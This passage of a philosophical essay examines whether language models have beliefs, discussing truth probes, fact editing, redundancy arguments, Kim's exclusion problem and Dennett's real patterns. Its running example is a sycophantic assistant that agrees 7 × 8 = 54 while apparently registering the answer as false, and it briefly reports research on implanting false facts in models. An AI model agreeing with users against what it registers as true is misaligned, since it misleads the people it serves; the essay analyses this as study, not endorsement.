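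A probe can therefore score very well at a layer where it is not detecting truth at all. It also seems that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported need not occur at every layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that it may not occur in every model either, and that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe. That paper tests models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B on six topics, but counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. A probe could pass at 0.55 and still be useless for determining whether a model believed a particular sentence.

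*Social Priors* (2026) reports a more demanding test, which applies Bürger's method to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The researchers fitted one general truth direction at layer 49. It separated true from false perfectly among plain statements and among negated ones. They then used the same direction, without refitting it, in 15 models on 200 new statements. AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96, and the direction still worked after the models received additional training.

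Individual readings can be unreliable even when the AUC is high. When the researchers set the threshold to allow only 1 per cent false positives, the median detection rate fell to 50 per cent. At 5 per cent false positives, it was 76 per cent. The direction is therefore much better for sorting a large set of statements than for determining what a model registers about any one of them.

*Social Priors* also tests coherence beyond ordinary facts. It uses models that each treat one invented "world" as true and three others as false. Negating the claims should lower the probe's scores for a model's own world and raise them for the worlds it rejects. A probe that merely responded to familiar topics would not show this pattern, because negating a claim leaves its topic unchanged.

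### Changing one fact

The same truth direction applies to all the sentences a model reads, so finding one does not show that the model stores "Paris is in France" separately from "Rome is in Italy". To test for separate storage, researchers try to change one fact and see what else changes. Ramsey and colleagues did not report trying this with their network.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact. They gave it a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added random noise to the words naming the subject, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name, had a large effect on the probability of the correct answer.

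They then treated a grid of weights in one of those layers as a memory like the four-weight example above. The cue is the activation for the subject, and the output contains what the model has learned about it. They calculated a change to the grid that would give one cue a new output while changing the outputs for other cues as little as possible. After such an edit, a model could write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, even when they rephrased the question, and facts about most other subjects stayed the same. The edit changed a great many weights slightly, as in the four-weight memory, but its effect was fairly specific.

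Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the discovery of this sort of hidden code would damage their argument. But later experiments put the location of the fact in doubt. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared the layers where restoring activations had the largest effect with the layers where editing worked best, and found almost no relationship. Researchers could change a fact by editing layers where, according to the first method, it wasn't stored.

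One explanation is that the two methods measure different things. Restoring an activation shows that information passes through a place during a run, while an edit shows that a change there can override the answer. Similarly, someone can intercept a letter at several points on its route, none of which need be where it was written. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found where a fact is stored, though the result doesn't show that facts have no separate storage.

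The clustering of beliefs that Egan described also poses a problem for editing. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would stop recommending it to visitors to Paris. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also from 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether edited models drew such consequences and found that, with the main editing methods, they often did not. An edit that changes only the answers to a few phrasings is too isolated to count as a change of belief, because it has only altered a habit of completing sentences.

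*The Mirage of Model Editing*, a 2025 paper by Wanli Yang and colleagues, found that previous evaluations of early editing methods had fed the model the correct answer piece by piece. When the edited models had to write the answer unaided, success fell from around 96 per cent to 38.5 per cent.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) comes closer to the philosophical question by measuring how deeply a model has taken in an implanted fact. It tested whether the model used the fact in reasoning several steps away and kept to it when challenged, and whether probes gave similar results for implanted facts and normally learned ones. Direct edits to the weights did poorly. Further training on many invented documents written as if the fact were true often produced something that behaved like ordinary knowledge. This method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic facts about the world,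 which remained brittle and gave different probe results.

On this evidence, language models fall between a semantic network and the way Ramsey and colleagues described their own network. Researchers can change what a model treats as true about one subject without retraining it on everything else, which would be hard to explain if its information were inseparable. But an edit makes a deep change only if related answers change too, and nobody can yet point to the weights that hold one fact and no other. These findings fit easily with Egan's version of folk psychology, but not with one that requires a separate item for each belief.

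### Finding "54 is false" inside the assistant

Suppose researchers use a truth direction to test the assistant that agreed with the user. They record its activations at the end of "7 × 8 = 54" in that conversation, before it says the user is right, and the score is clearly on the false side.

One such score would be weak evidence, because a strict threshold often misses. The researchers could strengthen it by testing Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. "7 × 8 = 56" and "7 × 8 is not 54" should both score as true. The direction should also work for claims about other multiplications, capitals and chemical elements. Pushing the activations along the direction should change what the assistant says about 7 × 8, at least when no user is pressuring the assistant.

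If the assistant passed all these tests, researchers would have good reason to say that it registers the user's answer as wrong while agreeing with it. That would rule out the explanation that it can't do the sum. It would also support the first half of the bystander's phrase, "knows better", against an eliminativist who expects to find nothing that plays that role. Pandey's experiments on trivia already provide some evidence for this.

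The score would not support the claim that the assistant "wants to please". A model could register the error and repeat 54 because it tends to copy numbers from the conversation, with nothing in it that responds to approval. To support that claim, researchers would need to find a state that responds to what the user would like to hear and show that it leads to agreement in many different situations. The score also would not settle whether the assistant believes 54 is wrong or only marks it as something people generally call wrong, which is a further dispute about what probes can detect.

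An AI assistant's network might store "7 × 8 = 56" as an association that researchers could edit, or it might work out the answer each time from more general machinery. To find out, researchers could try to change this product alone and then check 8 × 7, 56 ÷ 8 and 7 × 9. If they could not change it without disrupting the rest of the multiplication table, the network would have no separate item to identify as the belief. Ramsey and colleagues would count that against saying that the assistant believes 7 × 8 is 56. Most people would not, because they credit one another with beliefs about numbers that nobody has ever compared, such as that a million and three is more than twelve.

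## Whether a full mechanistic description makes belief talk redundant

Suppose interpretability researchers could trace every answer an assistant gives, including the 54 and the 56, to particular weights and activations. Whether or not they found separate beliefs along the way, they would have a complete explanation of its behaviour, and it isn't obvious what talk of belief could add. Some writers think we already know enough to draw this conclusion. Their argument has three steps:

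1. Matrix multiplication (the arithmetic that turns one list of activations into the next) or next-token prediction fully explains everything a language model outputs.
2. Something that already has a full explanation needs no other.
3. So talk of what the model believes explains nothing.

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) says that a language model, unlike a human, has no belief about Mao and "just models a distribution of token sequences". In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin cites similar remarks by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who calls a language model an impressive statistical algorithm that "does not think or consider", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who compares such systems to autocomplete. Shevlin calls the inference behind such remarks the architectural redundancy argument.

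Even a sound redundancy argument would not establish eliminativism, because a statement can be true without adding anything to an explanation. For example, a doctor who calls a known virus a germ says something true but explains nothing more. To conclude that the model has no beliefs, one needs a further principle, such as Ockham's razor, the advice not to posit more things than one's explanations require. The razor applies only if a belief would be something in addition to the weights and activations, which a reductionist denies.

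### Marr's three levels

Shevlin replies that one can describe almost any intelligent system in several ways at once. He draws on David Marr, who argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that scientists can usefully analyse an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system is for, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses to do this, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

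Shevlin's example is how people sense temperature. The computational description is that they monitor whether their surroundings are too hot or too cold. The algorithmic description is that the nervous system compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors and combines them into a continuous estimate of skin temperature. The implementational description is that signals travel from neurons in the skin through the spinal cord to the cortex. Nobody thinks that describing the neurons shows the comparison doesn't happen, or that describing the comparison shows people don't monitor temperature.

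Shevlin treats matrix multiplication as an algorithmic description of a language model and next-token prediction as a computational one. If both descriptions can be true at once, it is hard to see why they should rule out a psychological one.

Marr's three levels do not include a psychological one, as Shevlin notes. The reply therefore shows only that belief talk could be true of a system that also has a complete lower-level description, and Shevlin claims no more than this. One can describe a pocket calculator at all three levels, but few people would say that it believes 7 × 8 is 56. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls a similar inference the "Redescription Fallacy" and recommends using experiments on trained models, rather than general facts about how they work, to settle what they can do.

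People who say that a model just predicts tokens have to explain why they don't go further and call it just a number cruncher, as Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. The paper rejects that description because engineers adjusted the numbers in order to predict tokens. But engineers then train the model further to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it is more than a token predictor. The paper compares the model to Play-Doh, which its makers first sold as a wallpaper cleaner and later reworked into a toy. It also imagines one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the first is good at saying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. The example shows that "just predicts tokens" leaves something out, but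 the missing part might only be a fact about the training text rather than a belief.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set two conditions for a redundancy argument to succeed. The mechanistic explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting it means rejecting the mental one, and it must be the better of the two. They doubt that a mechanistic explanation is better when it amounts to a phrase like "matrix multiplication". That phrase explains an output of 54, 56 or a recipe for soup equally well, so it can't predict which will appear, while the bystander's explanation at least predicts when the assistant will give way.

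This is a fair criticism of slogans, but it weakens as interpretability improves. Chen and colleagues' account of the opinion heads, for example, predicts the effect of removing those heads. If mechanistic explanations eventually predict everything that belief explanations do, the redundancy argument will depend on whether the two kinds of explanation compete.

### The same argument about people

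When a person says "fifty-six", neurons control the muscles that produce the sound. If a complete lower-level explanation made belief talk redundant, a complete neuroscience would make talk of human beliefs redundant too. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that a critic of AI minds must either accept this or explain why lower-level explanations compete with belief explanations in a model but not in a person.

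Anyone who says that humans have beliefs but models don't cannot accept the argument that a full mechanistic description makes belief talk redundant, because it would apply to humans too. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists some differences between the two, including that models have no grounding in the physical and social world and no intention to communicate. These may be good reasons to deny that models have beliefs, but they belong to a separate argument, since they would be just as strong if nobody knew how a model computes its outputs.

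Even an eliminativist who likes the conclusion has good reason to reject the argument that a full mechanistic description makes belief talk redundant. Paul Churchland expected people to stop explaining even human behaviour in terms of beliefs, but he expected this because he thought folk psychology explained little and would not reduce to neuroscience, not simply because a lower-level explanation would exist. Physicists can explain a gas's behaviour by the motion of its molecules, and they still say that the gas has a temperature. If a full explanation at one level made every other level redundant, physicists would have to give up temperature, and neuroscientists would have to give up neurons, since physics could in principle explain those too.

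### What training on human text explains

Shevlin finds another argument more threatening than the architectural one. Language models often say that they are happy or have inner thoughts. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of such statements, so we would expect models to produce them whether or not they had the states described. On this argument, supposing that the states are also real is redundant at best, and at worst requires an implausible coincidence.

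Marr's levels do not answer this argument, because it concerns where the sentences came from, not how to describe the system that produces them. The argument does not apply equally to people, who learn words like "happy" by dealing with the world and with one another.

Models also produce plainly false statements about themselves. In 2025 Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine in its offices. Claudius wrote that it had visited an address in person and that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

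Suppose the user in the multiplication case later objects, and the assistant writes that it knew the answer was 56 but wanted to agree. The assistant might have written this regardless of what happened in its activations when it answered 54, because people often write such sentences after being caught out, even though it looks like a confession of what the bystander suspected.

The argument is much weaker against beliefs attributed on the basis of other behaviour. Training explains how the assistant came to answer 56, but schooling explains the same answer in a child, and nobody concludes that the child doesn't know the product. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logic problem as well as a prediction problem, and that a model may learn to reason by learning to predict such text. They accept, though,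 that training plausibly competes with consciousness as an explanation of why models report conscious experiences. Copying could explain why a model writes "I feel happy", since happy people have written it, but not how a model answers a multiplication that nobody has written down.

Even self-reports could be evidence that an AI has a mental state, if they were accurate. Suppose developers train two assistants on the same text, then train only one of them to defer to users, without including any descriptions of that habit. If each assistant then correctly reports whether it tends to defer, the text they share can't explain why their reports differ. Shevlin mentions accurate introspection in a footnote as a case where supposing that the mental state is real would improve the explanation.

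### Kim's exclusion argument

Scientists may find several descriptions of a system useful, but one can still ask which of them names the cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed this question about human minds. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out the three premises of his 2005 version:

- Supervenience: there is no mental difference without a physical difference.
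- Causal closure: every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
- Exclusion: a physical effect that has a sufficient physical cause doesn't also have a separate mental cause, since otherwise mind and body would systematically cause the same things twice over.

Suppose Anna wants a drink and reaches for a glass. Her desire has a basis in her brain, and that brain state is enough to move her arm. If her desire is something other than the brain state, it plays no further part in causing the movement. Kim thought it takes very little metaphysics to see this difficulty. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes his remark that it "arises from the very notion of causal explanation".

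Kim concluded that if a desire moves Anna's arm, it must be identical to the physical cause. This reduces desires to physical causes without denying that they exist. An eliminativist who used his argument against a model's beliefs would also have to show that those beliefs can't be identical to anything in the network. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sorts other replies by the principle they reject. Interactionist dualists deny that physical causes are always sufficient, compatibilists deny the exclusion principle, and epiphenomenalists deny that mental states cause anything. Jerry Fodor wrote that "it's the end of the world" if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching for it.

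The exclusion principle also casts doubt on many causes other than mental ones. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) finds the same problem in any system with levels of abstraction, and gives the example of whether a computer's chip or its video-player program causes a video to appear on the screen. The same problem arises in interpretability research. If the individual multiplications leave no causal role for a belief, they also leave none for an attention head or a truth direction. A researcher who explains the 54 by the opinion heads therefore assumes that something larger than a single multiplication can be a cause.

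### What makes the difference between 54 and 56

Many philosophers who reject exclusion rely on interventionism, the theory that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies the theory to neural networks, where researchers already test a mechanism by altering its parts one at a time. Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, used it to answer the exclusion argument. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives two tests that a mental state must pass to be what makes the difference to an action:

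1. If the agent did not have the state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had the state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

The table applies these tests to invented messages, comparing the bystander's explanation with the rival explanation that the assistant simply repeats any product it sees.

| The user's message | Would "54" please the user? | Answer if the assistant wants to please | Answer if it repeats products |
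|---|---|---|---|
| What is 7 × 8? | No | 56 | 56 |
| I think 7 × 8 is 54. Right? | Yes | 54 | 54 |
| Surely 7 × 8 makes 54? | Yes | 54 | 54 |
| My brother says 7 × 8 is 54. I bet him it isn't. | No | 56 | 54 |

One candidate cause of the assistant's answer of 54 to the second message is the exact list of activations at that moment. It fails the first test because, if the user had sent the third message instead, the activations would have been slightly different and the assistant would still have said 54. The state of expecting "54" to please the user does better, provided that the assistant answers 56 to the message about the brother. The assistant then says 54 when it is in that state, however the user phrases the question, and 56 when it is not. Raatikainen (2010), in *Causation, exclusion, and the special sciences*, concludes more generally that a mental state can be causally relevant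 when the physical state that realises it is not.

If the assistant answers 54 to the message about the brother, the belief-level explanation fails, because the assistant would have said 54 without expecting to please anyone. The presence of the number in the message would then better explain the answer.

The exact activations are a weak alternative to the belief, however, because researchers rarely explain an answer by the exact value of every activation. They use broader variables, such as whether the opinion heads carry "54", which could pass both tests as well as the belief does. Such a variable would also be more useful to an engineer who is about to ablate those heads. Chen and colleagues found that "Are you sure?" works through different heads, so ablating the opinion heads might leave the assistant just as likely to give way to that question. The description "wants to please" doesn't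 distinguish the two cases. For a user who can only change the message, the belief-level variable is more useful. Interventionism allows both variables to be causes, which contradicts the claim that only the lowest level contains causes, but it doesn't show that the broader variables have to be mental.

Michael Baumgartner objected in 2010 that interventionism, as Woodward had defined it, rules out mental causes. On that definition, testing whether a belief causes an action requires holding the other possible causes fixed, including the state of the brain. But nobody can change a belief without changing its physical basis. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that it is a mistake to hold the basis fixed. This seems right, since nobody can warm a room without changing the motion of its molecules either, and warming a room still melts ice. Shapiro, in *Mental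 Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that interventionism is the way to answer Kim. But he thinks that Woodward, List and List's co-author Peter Menzies were mistaken about multiple realization, the fact that different physical states can underlie the same mental state. The comparison between the second and third messages relies on this fact.

Interpretability researchers can test whether a network has such higher-level causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a precise account of how a higher-level description can fit a lower-level one. Roughly, researchers map groups of activations onto the values of a higher-level variable, such as whether "54" would please the user. They then change the activations so that the variable takes another value and check whether the answer changes as the higher-level explanation predicts. It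 is hard to decide which mappings to allow, because one could find almost any variable in a network with a contrived enough mapping.

### Can we do without treating a model as an agent?

List also uses difference-making in a larger argument about whether AI systems could have free will. He thinks a system has free will if it is an intentional agent with beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its intentional states. He does not claim that any current system meets these conditions.

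List tests whether a system is an agent by asking whether we need to treat it as one to explain what it does. Physicists have good evidence for gravity because assuming it exists explains how physical systems behave. Similarly, List argues, if the best explanation of a system attributes beliefs and goals to it, that is evidence that it really has them. He draws on Dennett but treats explanatory success as a sign of agency rather than what agency consists in. He also points out that people usually want to know why a system did one thing rather than another, such as why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction. Explanations that cite the system's options and goals answer this kind of question directly.

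List does not apply the argument to everything we could describe as an agent. We can say that a chess computer "wants" to win or a thermostat "believes" the room is cold, but we can explain both at least as well without these words, so he sees no need to attribute choices to them. He adds that if an AI system were too complex for anyone to explain in other terms, we could treat it as we treat humans.

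This makes the argument vulnerable to progress in interpretability, since a good enough mechanistic account would put the assistant in the same position as the chess computer. List would then lose his evidence that the assistant was an agent, although on his view it might still be one. He also quotes the philosopher John Campbell, who argued that psychological states act as "control variables" for what people do, and that the brain has no such variables at the physical level. Researchers have already found variables inside language models that control their answers. Marks and Tegmark, for example, changed a model's judgments by shifting its activations along a truth direction.

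But List could argue that this result supports his view. He counts a system as controlling its actions if the variables that control them are sometimes representations or goals, and a truth direction looks more like a representation than an arbitrary number. Interpretability's success would count against him only if the controlling variables were unrelated to the model's representations or goals.

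### Deep and shallow concepts

Shevlin thinks the redundancy argument contains one important insight, that some mental words depend on mechanism more than others. About 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning they report no mental images. Many of them can still tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, which most people do by rotating a mental image. Aphantasics tend to be slower but more accurate. We say that they do the task without a mental image, rather than with a different kind of one, because "mental image" refers to a particular way of doing it, and brain scans suggest that aphantasics use the visual system less.

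Shevlin calls a concept deep if whether it applies depends on the underlying mechanism, and shallow if the mechanism makes little difference. Nausea is deep because it involves particular processes in the body. He thinks belief and desire are relatively shallow, since we attribute them on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour. Outside psychology, "swim" is deeper than "fly", because few people would say that submarines swim, while we readily say that aeroplanes fly.

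A mechanistic discovery can refute "the assistant has a mental image" more easily than "the assistant believes that 7 × 8 is 56". If the assistant solved rotation problems by manipulating coordinates, with nothing like visual processing, most people would deny that it pictured anything. If it multiplied by an unusual method, they could still say that it knew the answer. For "wants to please", the mechanism matters a great deal if the phrase means that the assistant feels warmly towards the user, and less if it means that the assistant aims at the user's approval.

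One could object that, whatever the mechanism, aphantasics lack mental images because they don't consciously experience any. Shevlin answers that philosophers seriously debate whether unconscious imagery exists, so being conscious can't simply be part of what "mental image" means.

Belief may also be deeper than Shevlin suggests. Fodor required beliefs to have a sentence-like structure, and Shevlin acknowledges that language models would not qualify on some theories of this kind. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of prerecorded conversations. Even without a theory like Fodor's, anyone who found out that the assistant worked this way would probably stop saying that it knew better. So calling belief "shallow" should mean that most discoveries about the mechanism, though not all, would leave the word in use.

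### Shanahan on the word "belief"

Shevlin admits that the difference between deep and shallow concepts may be largely a matter of how we use words. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher whom critics often cite as a reductionist, thinks the question of whether models have beliefs is also about how we use words. In an earlier paper, he wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that he meant to reduce models to token prediction. Following Wittgenstein, he asks when the word "belief" is appropriate. He regrets phrases such as "reduced to next-token prediction" and would now write "cast as" instead of "reduced to".

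Shanahan's answer depends on what the whole system can do. A bare language model only assigns probabilities to the next token, and he finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. A chatbot built around the model behaves, so one can speak loosely of what it thinks. But if someone asks it whether a pot across the room is full of water, it can't go and look. For Shanahan, "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that can find such things out and change what they say and do as a result. The word needs fewer caveats for systems that can see images, retrieve web pages or run programs, and fewest for those that control a body.

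Each of these systems may contain a next-token predictor, so the mechanism alone doesn't determine when Shanahan would use the word. His reason for caution is also weaker for multiplication than for the pot, because finding out what 7 × 8 is doesn't require going to look at anything, and an assistant that can run a program can check the product.

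## Dennett's reply that intentional patterns are real

Shanahan treats whether a machine has beliefs as a question about how people use the word "belief". Dennett thought that the word also describes something in the world. He made his fullest case for this in *Real Patterns* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1991), where he argued that beliefs are as real as any other regularity that lets people predict what will happen, even if nobody can match each belief with a separate thing in the brain.

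Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity is a point in the empty space inside it, yet physicists use such points all the time. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected that they are obviously real. Dennett suggested that the two criticisms might cancel out. He then defined another point, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody can predict anything with it. Dennett cared more about that difference than about whether abstract points exist, and he used simpler cases to explain it.

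### Black bars in a noisy picture

Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with alternating groups of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produced five black bars. It also added random noise by turning some black dots white and some white dots black. The bars are almost perfect in one frame, but frame F has so much noise that nobody can see them.

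Suppose Anna wants to send one of these frames to Ben. She can send what Dennett calls the bit map, a dot-by-dot list that uses one bit (a single yes or no) for each dot and takes 900 bits. Or she can send the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett built on this definition and counted a pattern as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description.

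One can put numbers on the test, although Dennett did not. If p is the share of dots that noise has flipped, information theory gives the approximate number of bits Anna needs to record which ones they are:

900 × H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Share of dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on 900 bits, before adding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
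| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Anna also has to send the rule, which might take a few dozen bits. With half the dots flipped, the rule saves nothing, so her message is slightly longer than the bit map. Dennett concluded the same about frame F.

Two of Dennett's frames have 25 per cent noise, and describing them in fewer bits than the bit map requires a clever code. If Anna listed the 225 exceptions by number, she would need ten bits for each, or 2,250 in all, far more than the bit map uses. The bars in these frames pass Dennett's test only because a better code exists, and the test doesn't require anyone to have found it.

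Dennett argued that giving each frame a short name, such as F, would not beat the test, because a naming system has to cover every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so most of the names would be about as long as the 900-bit map.

People see the bars at once because human eyes detect edges well. If Anna converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, Ben would probably see no pattern, although the string would contain the same one. Knowledge matters too. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and remember it accurately, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Dennett holds that an observer's eyes and training affect which patterns she notices but don't create the patterns.

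### A chess player made of cells

The frames don't do anything, so Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, each cell changes according to how many of its eight neighbours are on:

- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
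- Otherwise, the cell is off at the next tick.

Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the cells around them are off. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The two end cells have only one each, so they turn off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

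Some shapes, such as the glider, travel. A glider is a group of five cells that regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. One can find where it will be after 400 ticks by applying the rule to all the cells around it 400 times, or simply predict that it will be 100 cells to the south-east unless it runs into something. It might run into an eater, a shape that destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself.

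At the level of cells in the Game of Life, nothing moves and the rule has no exceptions. At the level of gliders and eaters, objects move, persist and destroy one another, but every generalisation about them has exceptions because stray cells can disrupt them. Predicting what gliders will do is therefore less certain than calculating every cell, but it takes much less work.

In principle, one could use these shapes to build a computer that can run any program. Dennett cites a book by William Poundstone, who calculated that a version able to copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. An observer far enough away to see the whole screen would see only a faint glow.

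Such a machine could run a chess program and play against itself. An observer could predict it perfectly by working out the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. She could also treat it as a computer and follow its symbols, or treat it as a chess player and ask what White's best move is. The last method takes a few minutes' thought, but it could fail if the program plays badly or if debris drifts in and breaks the machine.

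The example bears on the redundancy argument because everyone knows the complete law from the start, and the chess description is still useful. Without it, nobody could predict the next move in any reasonable time. Dennett thought such descriptions reduce the work of prediction just as much in ordinary life. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but nobody will ever do it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

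### Jones and Brown place their bets

More than one pattern can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones uses the plain rule for the bars and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown uses a more complicated rule that captures some of the order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes. Brown says that his pattern is the real one and that Jones has found a mere appearance. Jones answers that his pattern can't be an illusion because it is making him rich. His rule is so easy to use that he can place many more bets.

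A small example from Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, shows the same trade. Copying out the string 0110111001101110 takes 16 bits. The rule "repeat 01" needs only two bits but gets ten digits wrong, while "repeat 01101111" needs eight and gets two wrong. If each error costs one more bit, the totals are 12 and 10. Both are shorter than the copy, so both rules describe real patterns. (Repeating 01101110 would do better still, with eight bits and no errors.)

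The choice of rule depends on how serious mistakes would be and how much time one has. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most purposes, although Einstein's is more accurate. A bystander who says that an assistant "wants to please" likewise gives up some accuracy to save time.

Dennett then moved from patterns of dots to people, giving Jones and Brown different accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree and both predict her well, but they sometimes lead to different bets. In Dennett's starkest case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that if both accounts do equally well in the long run, both patterns are real, and there is no further fact about which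 account lists Ella's true beliefs.

Dennett still thought some interpretations are better than others. An interpreter who keeps inventing odd beliefs to explain his failed predictions, such as that Ella mistook bullets for wrapped chocolates, has misunderstood her. Nobody can tell in advance which account will predict best. If Brown did better on Ella's moods and Jones did better on her dinners, someone could combine their accounts and predict her better than either of them.

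One might object that Ella's last moments would show what she intended. Dennett agreed that the evidence would by then favour Brown, but he thought that anyone who examines it in such detail has stopped treating Ella as an agent and begun to study how she works.

I find this unconvincing for such a grave decision, because people often reveal such an intention in what they say and do, which is the evidence an interpreter is supposed to use. An account of Ella that missed this intention would be worse than one that was wrong about lobster. The argument is more plausible for smaller matters, such as whether someone who never checks her lottery ticket believes it might win.

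### Where the pattern comes from

Dennett is willing to say that there may be no fact about what Ella truly believes, which separates him from philosophers who are surer that beliefs are real. Fodor thought that folk psychology works because the brain contains sentences in an inner language. On his view, those sentences form a perfectly clear pattern, which mistakes and distractions obscure when people act. Dennett's frames were made this way, with the program printing exact bars that noise then obscured.

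Dennett printed another set of frames by nearly the opposite method. He scattered dots around five centres, thickly in the middle and thinly further out, so there were no edges. Then he repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots at random and made all three match the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step had drawn any. A careful observer could tell these frames from the first set, but Dennett thought it could be reasonable to ignore the difference and describe both as bars.

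Dennett suspected that beliefs become distinct in a similar way. What goes on in Anna's brain may be a matter of degree, but when someone asks whether she trusts Ben, she has to answer in words, and words are separate items. He took this idea from Churchland, who had compared a spoken sentence to the shadow of a more complicated solid. Dennett added that evolution and learning can lead a creature to follow good rules of reasoning that are not written down anywhere inside it, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics. If he is right, people could reason as if they had separate beliefs even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network is a good model of their memory.

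Davidson also thought that beliefs are patterns in what people do, and that two interpretations of someone can be equally good. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett called this a flawed analogy because the two scales never lead to different predictions about the weather, whereas Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella will do.

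Rorty, who had once compared sensations to demons, was by now further from realism than either of them. Dennett describes Rorty as holding that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. He asked how Rorty could then explain why folk psychology works better than astrology, which also has devoted followers and an elaborate system. He observed that no one has got rich by betting on astrological predictions, although people have got rich by selling them.

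### What Churchland would have to find

Paul Churchland did not deny that folk psychology predicts behaviour well. In 1979, two years before he called it a candidate for elimination, he described it as "a marvelous intellectual achievement". He expected neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better that people would abandon the old one, except perhaps in daily life.

Dennett agreed that neuroscientists will be able to predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise. They are bound to manage this eventually, since they could in principle describe every neuron. But that description would be a bit map of the brain, a list of every element. Predictions from physics are more accurate than predictions from design, which are more accurate than predictions from belief and desire, but each gain in accuracy requires more calculation and makes the method harder to use in new situations. People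 won't give up a fairly reliable method that takes little calculation for one that is scarcely shorter than the full list, just as they didn't stop talking about tables when they learned about atoms.

To displace folk psychology, neuroscientists would need a description that is both general and more useful. Dennett allowed that there might be one, but he thought Churchland was "only playing a hunch" in expecting it, and that scientific progress in general did not support the hunch.

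For a frame with 25 per cent noise, the rule for the bars takes a few dozen bits and gets three dots in four right, while the bit map takes 900 bits and gets every dot right. To win the bet, Churchland needs something between the two, such as a rule of a hundred bits that gets about nineteen dots in twenty right. His imagined science of solids in four or five dimensions would be a rule of that sort rather than a list of neurons. Dennett's argument therefore defeats the view that a complete description of the brain would be enough to displace belief, but it leaves open Churchland's hope of finding such a rule.

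Even if neuroscientists found such a rule, beliefs would still be real by Dennett's test, just as Jones's rule is still shorter than the bit map when Brown's is better. Folk psychology would then fall into disuse, as Churchland predicted, but the claim that there are no beliefs would still be wrong.

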